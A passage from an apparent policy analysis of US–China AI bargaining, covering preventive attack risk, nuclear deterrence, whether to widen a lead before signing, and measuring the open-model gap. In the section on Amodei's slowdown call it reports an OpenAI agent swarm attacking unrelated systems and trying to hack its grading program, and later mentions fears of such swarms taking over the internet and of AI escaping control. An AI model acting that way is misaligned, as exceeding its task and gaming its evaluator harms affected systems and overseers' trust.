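The four variables can offset one another. A large shift in power may not lead to an attack if no attack would work, and an easy target may be safe if nobody expects its owner to become dangerous. Burdette and Demelash find that the chance of war is low in absolute terms. It is highest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first state's advantage to last.

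*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* finds, as did an earlier version of the paper, that a state is relatively more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. One plausible reason is that a state with AGI would know what the technology can do and could use it in the attack, while a state without it would have to act on a forecast.

The follower therefore also risks being attacked by the leader if it races during a delay and nearly catches up. A negotiator for the follower should weigh this risk along with the financial cost of racing.

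Clark points out that the better advisers convince government leaders that AI will be immensely powerful, the more reason those leaders have to consider an attack.

### Nuclear weapons and the cost of fighting

Fearon, whose models of bargaining and war appeared in earlier sections, argues in the same collection as Mueller that AI is unlikely to end mutual nuclear vulnerability. This is the ability of nuclear powers to destroy each other's cities whatever happens on the battlefield.

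To escape this vulnerability, a state with advanced AI would need to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike or stop them all from reaching their targets. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. The rival could add decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Even an excellent missile defence would leave other ways to deliver a bomb, such as smuggling it into a port or placing it on the seabed.

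Fearon concludes that an AI leader could become far richer than a nuclear-armed follower and still be unable to conquer it. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. He compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk. The side that cares more can win even if it is weaker.

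Fearon allows for exceptions. AI that could control people's minds would overturn the argument, though he considers this fanciful. A sudden advantage in cyberwarfare could help a state win conventional battles for a time. Even a modest improvement in first-strike capability could start a dangerous nuclear arms race, or frighten both sides in a crisis.

A follower can credibly threaten to use nuclear weapons if its survival is at stake, but not over the price of computing power or its share of AI profits. So if Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed follower has less reason to fear conquest but may still expect a much worse deal next year. It would probably respond with a trade restriction or covert sabotage. A follower without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally has more to fear, but is usually less able to stop the leader.

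Mueller's chapter explains why Fearon's argument may not be enough to prevent an attack. Deterrence depends on what leaders believe and expect about AI, whether or not they are right. A government that wrongly thought its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons could still attack. Mueller also notes that China might not want to attack. It could let American companies reach AGI first, copy their work and try to make better use of it, in which case espionage would serve it better than sabotage.

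Both arguments bear on Powell's condition for when bargaining fails. Between very patient parties, it fails if the leader's chance of winning rises by more than d/(1 − d), where d is the share of all benefits that fighting would destroy. Fearon's argument implies that AI would raise a leader's chance of conquering a nuclear power only slightly, while fighting would destroy a great deal. Suppose the leader's true chance rises from 50% to 55% and fighting would destroy 40% of the benefits. Bargaining would fail only if the rise were more than 67 percentage points, so a rise of 5 points is far too small to lead to war.

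Now suppose the follower's government expects the leader's chance to rise from 50% to 95% and thinks a limited attack would destroy only 20% of the benefits. The expected rise is 45 points and the threshold is 25, so the government has reason to attack. In this example, neither mistake alone would give it that reason. If it overestimated only the leader's growth, the expected rise of 45 points would be below the correct threshold of 67. If it underestimated only the damage, it would expect the real rise of 5 points, which is below 25.

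The harm from fighting a nuclear power is hard to overlook, which is some reason for optimism about avoiding a large war. Covert sabotage is more worrying because a government could easily believe it would suffer little as a result. Sabotage would usually gain it less than winning a war, since sabotage mostly buys time. But a small attack can lead to a larger conflict, and each side would have to guess the other's limits.

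### Attacks on nuclear programmes

States have attacked rivals' nuclear facilities to stop them from getting the bomb, the nearest historical parallel to sabotaging an AI project. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons were targeted. The first attack came in 1943, when Allied forces struck a plant in Norway important to Nazi Germany's nuclear research. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007.

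Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear programme or seriously considered doing so. Counting only the attacks would leave out governments that came close but stopped, such as the United States, which considered crippling China's programme in the early 1960s.

Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states were more inclined to attack when the two countries had fought before, when the country developing the weapons was highly autocratic, and when their foreign policy interests differed. Fear of military retaliation or international condemnation did not deter states as earlier scholars had expected. Fuhrmann and Kreps conclude that states will accept substantial harm to themselves to stop a programme they see as a serious threat. This supports Mueller's emphasis on beliefs. The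 American view of China fits at least two of the three conditions.

The record is less clear on whether attacks work. According to the political science website Good Authority, some past attacks made it harder for the target to build nuclear weapons. Israel could damage the Iraqi and Syrian programmes because each had concentrated its facilities in one place. Iran spread its facilities out, which Good Authority predicted would make an attack less likely. But Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, so dispersal does not always deter an attacker.

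An attack can also make the target try harder. An analysis from Harvard's Belfer Center argues that Israel's 1981 strike led Iraq to pursue nuclear weapons with much more focus and determination. By the time the Gulf War interrupted the programme in 1991, Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon. Sabotage of an American AI company might similarly lead the US government to take over the company's security, move the work to protected sites and increase spending on it.

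The comparison with AI is limited in several ways. The target countries in this record did not yet have nuclear weapons, so attackers did not risk nuclear retaliation from them. The finding that fear of retaliation did little to deter attacks may therefore not apply to the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons. The sample is also small, at about a dozen attacks, and some took place during wars already under way, when another bombing raid added little to the danger. Nuclear facilities are also fairly specialised, whereas the data centres that train frontier models may also serve banks, hospitals and ordinary customers. An attack on them would do more damage to civilian life and would be harder to present as a limited measure.

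In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. This shows that a state already at war may see data centres as legitimate targets, but not that a state would start a war to stop an AI project.

### A checklist for judging the risk

An adviser can estimate the risk for a particular follower by answering four questions. The answers should describe what the follower's government believes as well as what the adviser thinks is true.

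1. **How large and fast is the expected shift?** Estimate how much more the leader could demand after one year and after three. A forecast that the leader will earn more matters much less than one that it will be able to disable the follower's armed forces. Look at what the follower's officials say in private and where they spend money, since public warnings may be a bargaining tactic.
2. **How visible is it?** List what the follower can see, such as new data centres, chip purchases and released models, and what it has to guess, such as the abilities of unreleased systems. Then ask how it is likely to fill the gaps. A follower that assumes the worst may act on growth that is not happening, while one that sees too little may not react until the leader is far ahead.
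3. **How costly would action be?** Work through the follower's measures from the mildest to the most extreme, and include lost trade, retaliation and escalation for each. Estimate the chance that the leader could identify the attacker, and whether it could prove this to its allies. A cheap measure that the follower can deny deserves more attention than a missile strike it would never risk.
4. **Would it work?** Count the sites, suppliers and people whose loss would delay the leader by at least six months. Compare that delay with the time the follower needs to catch up or reach a deal. If the leader could recover sooner, or would respond by working faster, the follower has little to gain from an attack, although its government may not realise this.

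## Deciding whether to widen the lead before signing

Some American policy experts and AI executives think the United States should widen its lead over China before making any serious agreement on AI. They are thinking mainly about safety rules and security, but their argument is about when the leader's bargaining position will be strongest, so it applies equally to benefit-sharing agreements.

### The case for bargaining from far ahead

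McGuire, who led US–China AI policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, argued in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that China would not negotiate seriously on AI safety while it thought it could catch up. Writing shortly before Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, he put the American lead at eight months, which he considered large but not large enough to discourage China. He expected China to refuse limits on AI development, or to accept them and cheat, because the limits would stop it from closing the gap.

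McGuire cites the AI safety talks that the United States and China held in 2024. The United States sent technical experts to explain the risks both countries faced, and China sent diplomats who complained about export controls on chips. Leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages, and they think Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline.

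McGuire sees three ways to change China's attitude. The United States could let China catch up and hope that it behaves well, or wait for an AI crisis frightening enough to make both sides negotiate. The third option, which he prefers, is to widen the gap by closing loopholes in the export controls. Chinese companies can still buy some American chips, smuggle others and rent computing power abroad. Without these sources, McGuire thinks, the American lead could grow to 18 or 24 months. China would then fear American AI enough to accept limits on its own systems in return for modest limits on American ones. It would also be more likely to comply, because it would expect the United States to detect and punish cheating.

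In the waiting test, the loss from waiting is whatever the leader could have gained from a deal today. If McGuire is right that no effective agreement is available yet, this loss is zero, and even a small improvement in the leader's position justifies waiting. An adviser who disagrees with him should therefore start by looking for a deal that China would accept now and keep.

The record so far doesn't settle whether to widen the lead before signing. In 2024 the United States and China agreed that humans, not AI, would always decide whether to use nuclear weapons. McGuire calls this a special case because he can think of no other military use of AI that both would willingly give up. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that Bessent said in May 2026 that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because of the American lead. If he is right,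 the existing lead was enough to bring China into talks. Nobody yet knows how large a lead, if any, would make China accept limits on its own development.

McGuire's main historical example is the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. He points out that American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing substantial before it, and that within nine months of it the two countries had agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. But this example doesn't involve a growing lead. Both governments had been badly frightened, so it is closer to the kind of crisis McGuire doesn't want to wait for. Dulles's mistaken bet on American economic strength in 1955 is a closer parallel to waiting for a lead to grow.

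Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes a similar case for a lead of 12 to 24 months. One reason it gives is that if Chinese developers are close behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate. A large lead would also attract allies and give the United States more leverage over China on AI governance and trade. Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts and expects them to go best when the United States is far ahead. The company competes with Chinese developers, so it would profit from the restrictions it recommends.

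But if Salib is right that China won't accept being permanently second, a lead that looked permanent could make agreement harder to reach.

### From Amodei's coalition to his call for a slowdown

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a plan that gives benefit sharing a larger role. A coalition of democracies would gain an advantage in powerful AI, partly by keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use that advantage to achieve military superiority, while offering the benefits of AI to a growing group of countries that supported it. Eventually the remaining adversaries would be so isolated that they would be better off giving up the competition and accepting the same offer.

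Under this plan, countries without frontier AI could receive benefits early, and only the rival would have to wait. Each country that joined would also leave the rival with fewer customers and partners, which would weaken its position if it refused a deal. But the plan faces the commitment problem, because the rival would have to believe that a coalition with military superiority would still honour its offer.

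In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei still wanted a democratic coalition to achieve predominance in AI and opposed selling China chips, chipmaking tools or data centres. He expected each generation of AI to help build the next, which could let the leader keep pulling further ahead. He also thought China was several years behind in making advanced chips in quantity, and that powerful AI would probably arrive within those years. If these forecasts are right, a leader has much to gain by waiting to sign.

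By September, Amodei's main concern had changed. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on companies to improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. And a swarm of AI agents at OpenAI had attacked computer systems unrelated to its task and tried to hack the program that was grading it. Amodei proposed that independent evaluators work inside each AI company, that companies in democracies coordinate on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thought even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

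*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) explains that Amodei would have democracies slow down only by as much as they are ahead of projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Slowing down alone would use up the United States' lead. If it is eight months ahead and spends six months on safety work, it has only a two-month lead left to bargain with. If China agreed to slow down by six months as well, the United States would get the same time for safety and still be eight months ahead. A leader that wants its lead mainly for safety therefore has a reason to sign early that McGuire's argument leaves out.

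Amodei's second essay on pacing includes, among its principles for legislation, a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Such a limit would also slow the growth that a leader is counting on when it delays signing.

President Trump replied to the September essay the next day. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters, according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He accepted that guardrails were possible but blamed "negative forces" for raising dangers he said would not happen. He also thought a capable president was the only guardrail needed, Chitwood reported in *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that hasty regulation would make the United States lose the race to China.

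David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, told AI companies to slow down if their unreleased models were frightening enough, and to stop pretending they needed permission. A company can slow down alone, but Sacks's reply doesn't address Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate on safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*).

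If the winner takes everything, a leader certain to win has little reason to share. But a leader that might lose has good reason to insure itself by signing a sharing agreement, and it can only do so before the result is known.

### What the leader could lose by waiting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this argument for early commitments in *Superintelligence* (2014). While nobody knows who will develop superintelligence first, everyone can gain from a promise to share, because anyone might need it. Once one party is clearly going to win, that party would only lose by making the same promise.

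This opportunity can disappear quickly. For example, suppose the winner will get 100 units and the loser nothing, and each side values what it gets by its square root, so 100 units are worth only twice as much as 25. A side with a 50% chance of winning would accept a guaranteed 25 instead of taking its chances. In general, a side whose chance of winning is p will accept a guaranteed 100p².

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader will accept | Least the follower will accept | Left to divide |
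|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 80% | 64 | 4 | 32 |
| 99% | 98 | almost 0 | 2 |

Of 100 units, a deal to share leaves 50 to divide beyond the two sides' minimum demands when the odds are even, but only 2 when the leader has a 99% chance of winning. The argument does not work for a government that values every unit equally, because it would demand at least 100 times its probability of winning, and the two sides' minimums would add up to the whole 100. It is also weak for a government that cares mostly about coming first. The follower gains nothing unless the promise to share binds the winner afterwards.

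Waiting also prolongs the race, and something could go badly wrong in that time. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In the two-year example, the leader gains 3 by stalling and expects a share of 73 in year 2. If signing would have prevented an accident that destroys that entire share, an additional risk of just over 4% is enough to cancel the gain. If the deal is permanent and δ is 0.94, the leader could accept an additional risk of up to about 23%. An agreement that only divided income would not prevent accidents, so this risk is a reason to sign early only if the deal also slows the race or improves safety.

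The physicist Max Tegmark criticised the coalition strategy on similar grounds in 2024. He argued that nobody has a convincing plan for controlling AI much more capable than people, so a race to build it is a suicide race, not an ordinary arms race. If whoever builds it first will lose control of it, a lead has no value in a negotiation. Tegmark wants both countries to build only AI they can control, and to make developers prove their systems are safe, as makers of aircraft and medicines must. He thinks this is in each country's own interest.

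Amodei and Tegmark disagree partly about which danger is greater. Someone who thinks companies will probably keep control of AI, and that a Chinese victory would mean lasting authoritarian rule, may prefer to race. Tegmark replies that even this person would be irrational to race without a credible plan for keeping control. By September 2026 Amodei also thought AI was advancing too fast for safety work to keep up, but he still wanted to preserve the American lead. Bauschard says Amodei contradicts himself, because he warns that AI might escape human control but treats it as an obedient military tool when he discusses China.

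A wider lead could also frighten China into acting early. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort if it thought American companies were close to AGI. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that treating AI as a winner-takes-all race raises the risk of conflict, possibly over Taiwan. McGuire wants China to see American AI as a profound risk to its security because he expects this to make it negotiate, but the same fear could instead lead China to apply preventive pressure.

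Delaying an agreement can also harm people outside the talks. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. If a sharing agreement would bring such treatments to other countries sooner, patients there would suffer from the delay, but neither side counts their losses when deciding whether to wait.

These drawbacks would matter less if slowing down simply handed the lead to China. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin rejects the idea that China would keep racing if the United States slowed down. A deal might also barely slow the leader if it included only the rules that safety advocates have proposed. Assuming a tenfold American advantage in computing power, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that those rules would affect the race by only 1% or 2%.

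### Whether the lead is growing

Waiting for a larger lead makes sense only if the lead is likely to grow. Most researchers measure the lead by comparing the best closed models, which are mainly American, with the best open models, many of which are Chinese. They count the months since a closed model first reached the score that an open model has today.

Most 2026 estimates of the gap are between four and seven months. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by the research group Epoch AI, gives an average gap of four months in general ability in May and six to seven months in cybersecurity in October. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), found a gap of four to seven months in hacking skills, smaller than in 2025.

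| Measurement | Date | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, many abilities combined | October 2025 | 3 |
| Epoch AI, many abilities combined | May 2026 | 4 |
| AISI, cybersecurity | most of 2025 | 6–10 |
| AISI, cybersecurity | July 2026 | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 |

The table shows no steady growth in the lead. The general gap rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, which is a small change given that both figures are rounded averages. In cybersecurity, AISI found that the gap had narrowed, and Epoch AI's later estimate is at the upper end of AISI's range. The two groups use different tests, so their estimates do not show that the gap widened again between July and October.

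The gap depends on the ability being tested, and open models seem to be further behind in hacking than in general ability. It also depends on whether the benchmark is public. *How far behind are open models?* examined 17 benchmarks and found that open models were four to six months behind on public ones but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. McGuire's figure of eight months is therefore high for a public benchmark but reasonable for a private one. The difference may be because developers train their models to do well on the public tests. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert similarly thinks closed models tend to be more reliable and useful than open models with similar scores, according to a summary by 4o4-ai.

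The gap has also shrunk before. On SemiAnalysis's combined scale, the open model Llama 2 scored 39.9 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. By December 2024, the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 had almost caught up with OpenAI's GPT-4o, scoring 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5. The study of 17 benchmarks found that the gap was smallest a month later, when DeepSeek released R1. A leader that had planned its negotiations around the earlier gap would have had a smaller lead than it expected.

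### Why a large advantage in computing power gives a short lead

The figures for computing power look much better for the United States. McGuire expected China to produce about 2% as much AI computing power as American companies in 2026, a fiftyfold gap. Anthropic cites an analysis that found Huawei would produce 4% as much as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, which would double Nvidia's advantage from 25-fold to fiftyfold. Anthropic also cites a study estimating that, with stronger restrictions, the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI industry.

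The fiftyfold figure compares what each country's companies produce, while the elevenfold figure compares what each country could use. China can use chips it didn't make, including those it bought before the controls or acquired despite them. The elevenfold figure is therefore more useful for judging how good China's next model will be. The fiftyfold figure is more useful for judging how China would cope if the United States cut off the chips it doesn't make.

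If the computing power behind the best models grew fourfold every year and nothing else affected their quality, a country with a tenth of the leader's computing power would be about 20 months behind, and one with a fiftieth would be about 34 months behind. The gap measured on benchmarks is much smaller than either estimate, so Chinese developers must be making up for the shortage in other ways.

Anthropic attributes this mainly to smuggled chips, data centres abroad and distillation. It cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on American chips in Southeast Asia. Chinese engineers have also found ways to get more out of limited computing power. Kyle Chan testified to a US House committee that Chinese companies had turned to better algorithms and engineering because they could not match American computing power. American developers also use much of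 their computing power to serve customers, which earns money but does not directly improve the next model.

4o4-ai quotes Lambert, writing in mid-2026, as surprised that the best closed models had not pulled further ahead, given how much more computing power their developers had. Anthropic expects this computing advantage to matter more in future, because companies with more chips can run more experiments, and AI that does research will need chips too. This is plausible, but the measured gap does not yet show it.

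McGuire's forecast depends on the government closing the loopholes, so the gap so far can't refute it. In November 2026 the United States did restrict Chinese companies' use of American chips in data centres abroad. If McGuire and Anthropic are right about how much those companies rely on American technology, the gap should widen during 2027. A leader could set a date to check this instead of delaying indefinitely. If the gap on general tests is still about four months a year from now, the forecast will look much weaker.

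### What a gap in months can hide

A lead that stays the same in months can still grow in capability. If the best closed models gain 2 points a month on a test, a follower four months behind scores 8 points lower. If progress doubles to 4 points a month, the same four-month gap amounts to 16 points. Even if the follower narrowed the gap to three months, it would be 12 points behind, which is more than the original 8.

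Epoch AI found a gap of four months in early 2026, or about 8 points on its capabilities index, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In 2025, it had found a gap of three months, or about 7 points. The gap grew slightly in both months and points, but these rounded figures give no evidence that progress was speeding up. Amodei dates the acceleration to the summer, after the later measurement, so a new comparison in points would be more informative than another count of months.

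When progress is fast, a lead of a few months can be large. On Epoch AI's test of how well AI understands photographs of furniture assembly, the best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open models were about seven months behind. If the best score rose at a constant rate, seven months of progress added about 36 percentage points. McGuire believes that AI's cyber capabilities double every four months. At that rate, an eight-month lead would make the leader's systems 4 times as capable as the follower's, an 18-month lead about 23 times, and a 24-month lead 64 times. Bargaining power would grow much less, because an attacker that can already break into a system gains little from being able to do it many times over.

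Unreleased models add another uncertainty. The benchmarks cover models that outsiders can test, but developers may have better ones. The true gap is

measured gap + how long the leader holds models back − how long the follower holds models back.

If the measured gap is three months, but American companies hold models back for five months and Chinese companies for two, the true gap is six months. Anthropic first released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and it observes that Chinese companies increasingly keep their best models private too, so the measured gap could be too small or too large. According to NPR, Sacks told Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he could not see what they saw in their laboratories. If the president's advisers lack this information, Chinese negotiators are unlikely to have it, and they may not believe American claims about a hidden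 lead.

Delaying model releases may help the leader preserve its lead by preventing distillation and so strengthen its position next year. But the leader also earns less this year from models it doesn't sell, which makes waiting more expensive.

### Whether a longer lead improves the leader's fallback

A better model improves the leader's bargaining position only if it improves what the leader would get without an agreement or worsens what the follower would get. Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, describes how this works commercially: customers pay high prices for tasks that only the best closed models can do. Once an open model can do a task, the price falls sharply, and companies selling closed models have to earn their money from newer and harder tasks.

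Suppose the leader's models learn 10 valuable new tasks a month, and each task brings in 1 unit a year until the follower's models can do it too. With a four-month lead, the leader always has 40 tasks that the follower can't yet match, and earns 40 units a year from them. If the lead and the rate of progress stay the same, it will still earn 40 next year, even though its models will be much better. To raise its fallback to 66, as in the two-year example, it would need a lead of 6.6 months, 16.5 new tasks a month, or tasks that are worth more. The leader's progress is therefore a reason to wait only if it increases the income from being ahead.

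The follower may also benefit from the leader's progress. It can distil the leader's models or use them in its own research, as Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of doing, and it can buy products made with them. In the two-year example, the leader's fallback rises by 26 and the follower's falls by 10. Suppose the follower captures a fraction k of the leader's improvement. The gap between their fallbacks then widens by

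36 − 26k.

With no discounting, the leader gains by stalling before a two-year deal only if the gap between its fallback (what it would get without a deal) and the follower's widens by more than today's surplus of 30. This requires k, the share of the leader's improvement that the follower captures, to be below about 23%. If the follower captures half, its fallback rises from 30 to 33 instead of falling to 20. The leader then gets 66.5 in year 2 and 106.5 in total by stalling, compared with 110 by signing now.

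Copying matters less where a short head start is enough. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built a model like Mythos first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure before anyone else had a comparable system. A head start also helps defenders. With access to Mythos, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. They keep this benefit even if a rival later builds an equally good model.

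The advantage in hacking may not last long, however. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the Chinese open model GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, for about $1,000 each. Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that restricting access to Mythos matters much less once freely available models come close to it. If a leader offers access to a restricted cyber model as part of a deal, the offer may therefore lose value each month, which is a reason to sign sooner, while the follower still needs that access.

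Bauschard also questions whether the best model gives a country the most power. Military strength depends on factories, minerals, energy and trained people as well as software, and China may be ahead in some of them. Anthropic accepts part of this point, warning that China could gain more from AI than the United States, even with slightly worse models, if Chinese companies and armed forces adopted them faster. So an adviser should ask what the leader will be able to do next year that the follower can't copy, buy or defend against, and not rely on benchmark scores alone.

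### Findings that favour waiting or signing

In late 2026, the case for waiting rests more on forecasts than on measurements. The American lead is real, but it has not grown steadily in months, and Chinese companies have benefited from American progress. The best reasons to expect a larger lead are the growing gap in computing power and the possibility that AI will speed up its own development.

An adviser should answer the first question in the table before the others, because the leader loses nothing by waiting if no useful deal is available. The numerical thresholds come from the two-year example, so a real negotiation would need its own.

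| Question | Favours waiting | Favours signing | Evidence in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the follower accept and keep a useful deal now? | No | Yes | China has agreed to talks and to human control of nuclear weapons, but not to limits on its AI development |
| Is the lead growing in months? | Yes, on several kinds of test | No, or only on one | About 4 months on general tests in May and 6–7 in cybersecurity in October, with no steady growth |
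| Is the gap in ability growing? | Progress is speeding up and the follower isn't catching up | Progress is steady or the follower is catching up | Amodei reports much faster progress since the summer, but the last comparison in points came earlier |
| Does more computing power lead to better models? | The gap in models widens after the leader tightens export controls | The gap stays the same | Little effect by mid-2026; the November controls will provide a better test |
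| How much of the leader's progress can the follower copy or buy? | Less than about 23% | More than about 23% | Distillation and use of American chips appear widespread, but nobody has measured the share |
| How much does waiting add to the risk of a disastrous accident? | Less than 4% before a two-year deal, or 23% before a permanent one | More than that | Serious incidents in 2026, but no reliable estimate |
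| How sure is the leader of winning? | Almost certain | Unsure, and willing to insure against losing | A lead of months, which followers have closed before |
| What does the leader want the lead for? | Better terms later | Time for safety work, which a mutual slowdown could provide | McGuire emphasises terms, and Amodei increasingly emphasises safety |

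## Telling deliberate stalling from other causes of delay

Talks can be slow even when nobody is stalling. Each side may be unsure how strong the other is, or both may expect to be stronger next year. They may doubt that they could check each other's compliance, or their negotiators may lack the authority to agree to anything. Each cause needs a different remedy. Better terms won't help if the negotiators can't accept them, and a follower that mistakes doubts about compliance for stalling may start an expensive race when inspections could have solved the problem.

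### Delay while each side learns how strong the other is

A leader knows more about its unreleased AI models, while the follower knows more about how much a confrontation would hurt it. In many models of international crises, such private information leads the other side either to accept the first offer or to go to war. Leventoğlu and Tarar (2008), in *Does Private Information Lead to Delay or War in Crisis Bargaining?*, show that it can lead to a peaceful delay instead.

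In the model, two states divide something worth 1 in every period, and only one is satisfied with the present division. Suppose the dissatisfied state has 0.1 now and a 50% chance of winning a war. War would cost the satisfied state 0.2 a period and the dissatisfied state either 0.1 or 0.3, and only the dissatisfied state knows which. Fighting is therefore worth either 0.4 or 0.2 a period to the dissatisfied state. The satisfied state can offer 0.4, which always prevents war, or 0.2, which leads to war if its rival's cost is low. If the dissatisfied state is very impatient, offering 0.2 is better for the satisfied state when it thinks there is less than a 40% chance that its rival's cost is low.

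A more patient state can reject the low offer and make a counteroffer. The satisfied state would give up as much as 0.7 to avoid a war. A rival that keeps 0.1 for one more period and then gets 0.7 receives an average of

0.1(1 − δ) + 0.7δ,

which is more than 0.4 if δ is above 0.5. Even the state with the least to fear from war then does better to keep talking. Leventoğlu and Tarar find that war remains possible among patient states, but they consider it less plausible, because it requires the most determined state to expect no gain at all from a later deal.

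This kind of delay is fairly easy to recognise because the parties change their offers. During the Agadir Crisis of 1911, the German foreign minister first demanded the entire French Congo in return for accepting a French protectorate over Morocco, and Germany eventually settled for much less without going to war. In the six-nation talks on North Korea's nuclear programme, the parties exchanged several offers and counteroffers between 2003 and an agreement in February 2007.

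Leventoğlu and Tarar list several things that make a state impatient, including a political leader's weak hold on office and a rival that grows stronger during the talks. Their formal model leaves out the rival's growth, which an AI follower does face. Uncertainty about the AI leader's hidden systems could therefore be more dangerous than Leventoğlu and Tarar's peaceful result suggests.

### Delay because both sides expect to gain

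A follower that expects to catch up has the same reason to wait as a leader that expects to pull ahead. In the two-year example, suppose the follower expects its fallback to rise from 30 to 40 while the leader's stays at 40. The follower's share in year 2 would then be 50, 5 more than today. That gain would not justify delaying a two-year deal, because the follower would give up 15 in year 1 by waiting. But if the deal were permanent and δ were 0.94, waiting would bring the follower a net gain of about 63.

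Suppose the leader still expects its own fallback to rise to 66 and the follower's to fall to 20. If they wait a year before signing a permanent deal, the leader expects a total worth 1,184 today and the follower expects 813. These add up to 1,997, but a deal signed today would produce only 1,667, so no split can give both sides as much as they expect from waiting.

*Waiting to Persuade* (Yildiz 2004) shows that optimism on both sides is not enough to cause delay. If both sides will be just as optimistic next year, they will be no closer to a deal then. Neither can expect good terms soon, so neither has reason to wait. They delay only if each also expects events to change the other's mind.

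In Yildiz's model, chance decides who makes the offer in each period, and a player who makes offers more often has more bargaining power. The players disagree about how often each will get to make one, and they revise their views as they watch. Their combined optimism is the amount by which their expectations add up to more than 100%. After t periods it is

Δ / (t + n),

where n measures how firm their first opinions were and Δ/n is the optimism they started with. Once optimism is falling by no more than (1 − δ)/δ a period, neither gains by waiting and they agree.

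For example, suppose each player expects to make 70% of the offers, so their expectations add up to 140%. Suppose also that their opinions are as firm as if they had already watched 10 rounds, which makes n 10 and Δ 4. If each round takes a month and δ is 0.995, as in the house sale, they settle after 15 months in the model. Their expectations still add up to 116% then, but the players are learning too slowly for either to hope to persuade the other. Equally optimistic players whose opinions were as firm as if they had watched 100 rounds would agree at once.

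When both sides are optimistic about their own prospects, both put off the deal, and each points to its own progress. This differs from deliberate stalling, where both sides can expect the same party to grow stronger. Optimistic sides may also be waiting for a particular event. Simsek and Yildiz, in *Durability, Deadline, and Election Effects in Bargaining*, study parties whose bargaining power changes only with important events such as elections, and who delay because they expect the next one to help them. Yildiz (2011) notes in *Bargaining with Optimism* that when a deadline is near, optimists tend to hold out until just before it. An adviser should therefore ask what news each side is waiting for. In AI, it might be the first tests of a new Chinese chip or the release of an American model.

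### Doubts about compliance and delegates without authority

A government can want a deal on the terms offered and still refuse to sign because it could not tell whether the other side was cheating. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is restrained too. Wagman proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which would not depend on trust. Negotiators with this problem spend their time negotiating inspections. They sign the promises they can check, or those that would do them little harm if the other side broke them, and refuse the rest.

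Delegates without authority read out prepared positions and refer new ideas to their capital. The delay should end when someone more senior takes over.

A party that is stalling can imitate both problems by demanding inspections it knows the other side will refuse, or by sending junior officials on purpose. Its behavior after the obstacle is gone is therefore better evidence of stalling than the obstacle itself.

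| Cause of delay | What the negotiators do | What should end the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | Exchange offers that gradually move | Evidence of each side's strength, such as tests of unreleased models |
| Both sides expect to gain | Both put off the deal, citing their own progress | Events that show whose forecast was right |
| Doubts about compliance | Argue about inspections and sign only what is cheap or easy to check | A method of checking that both accept |
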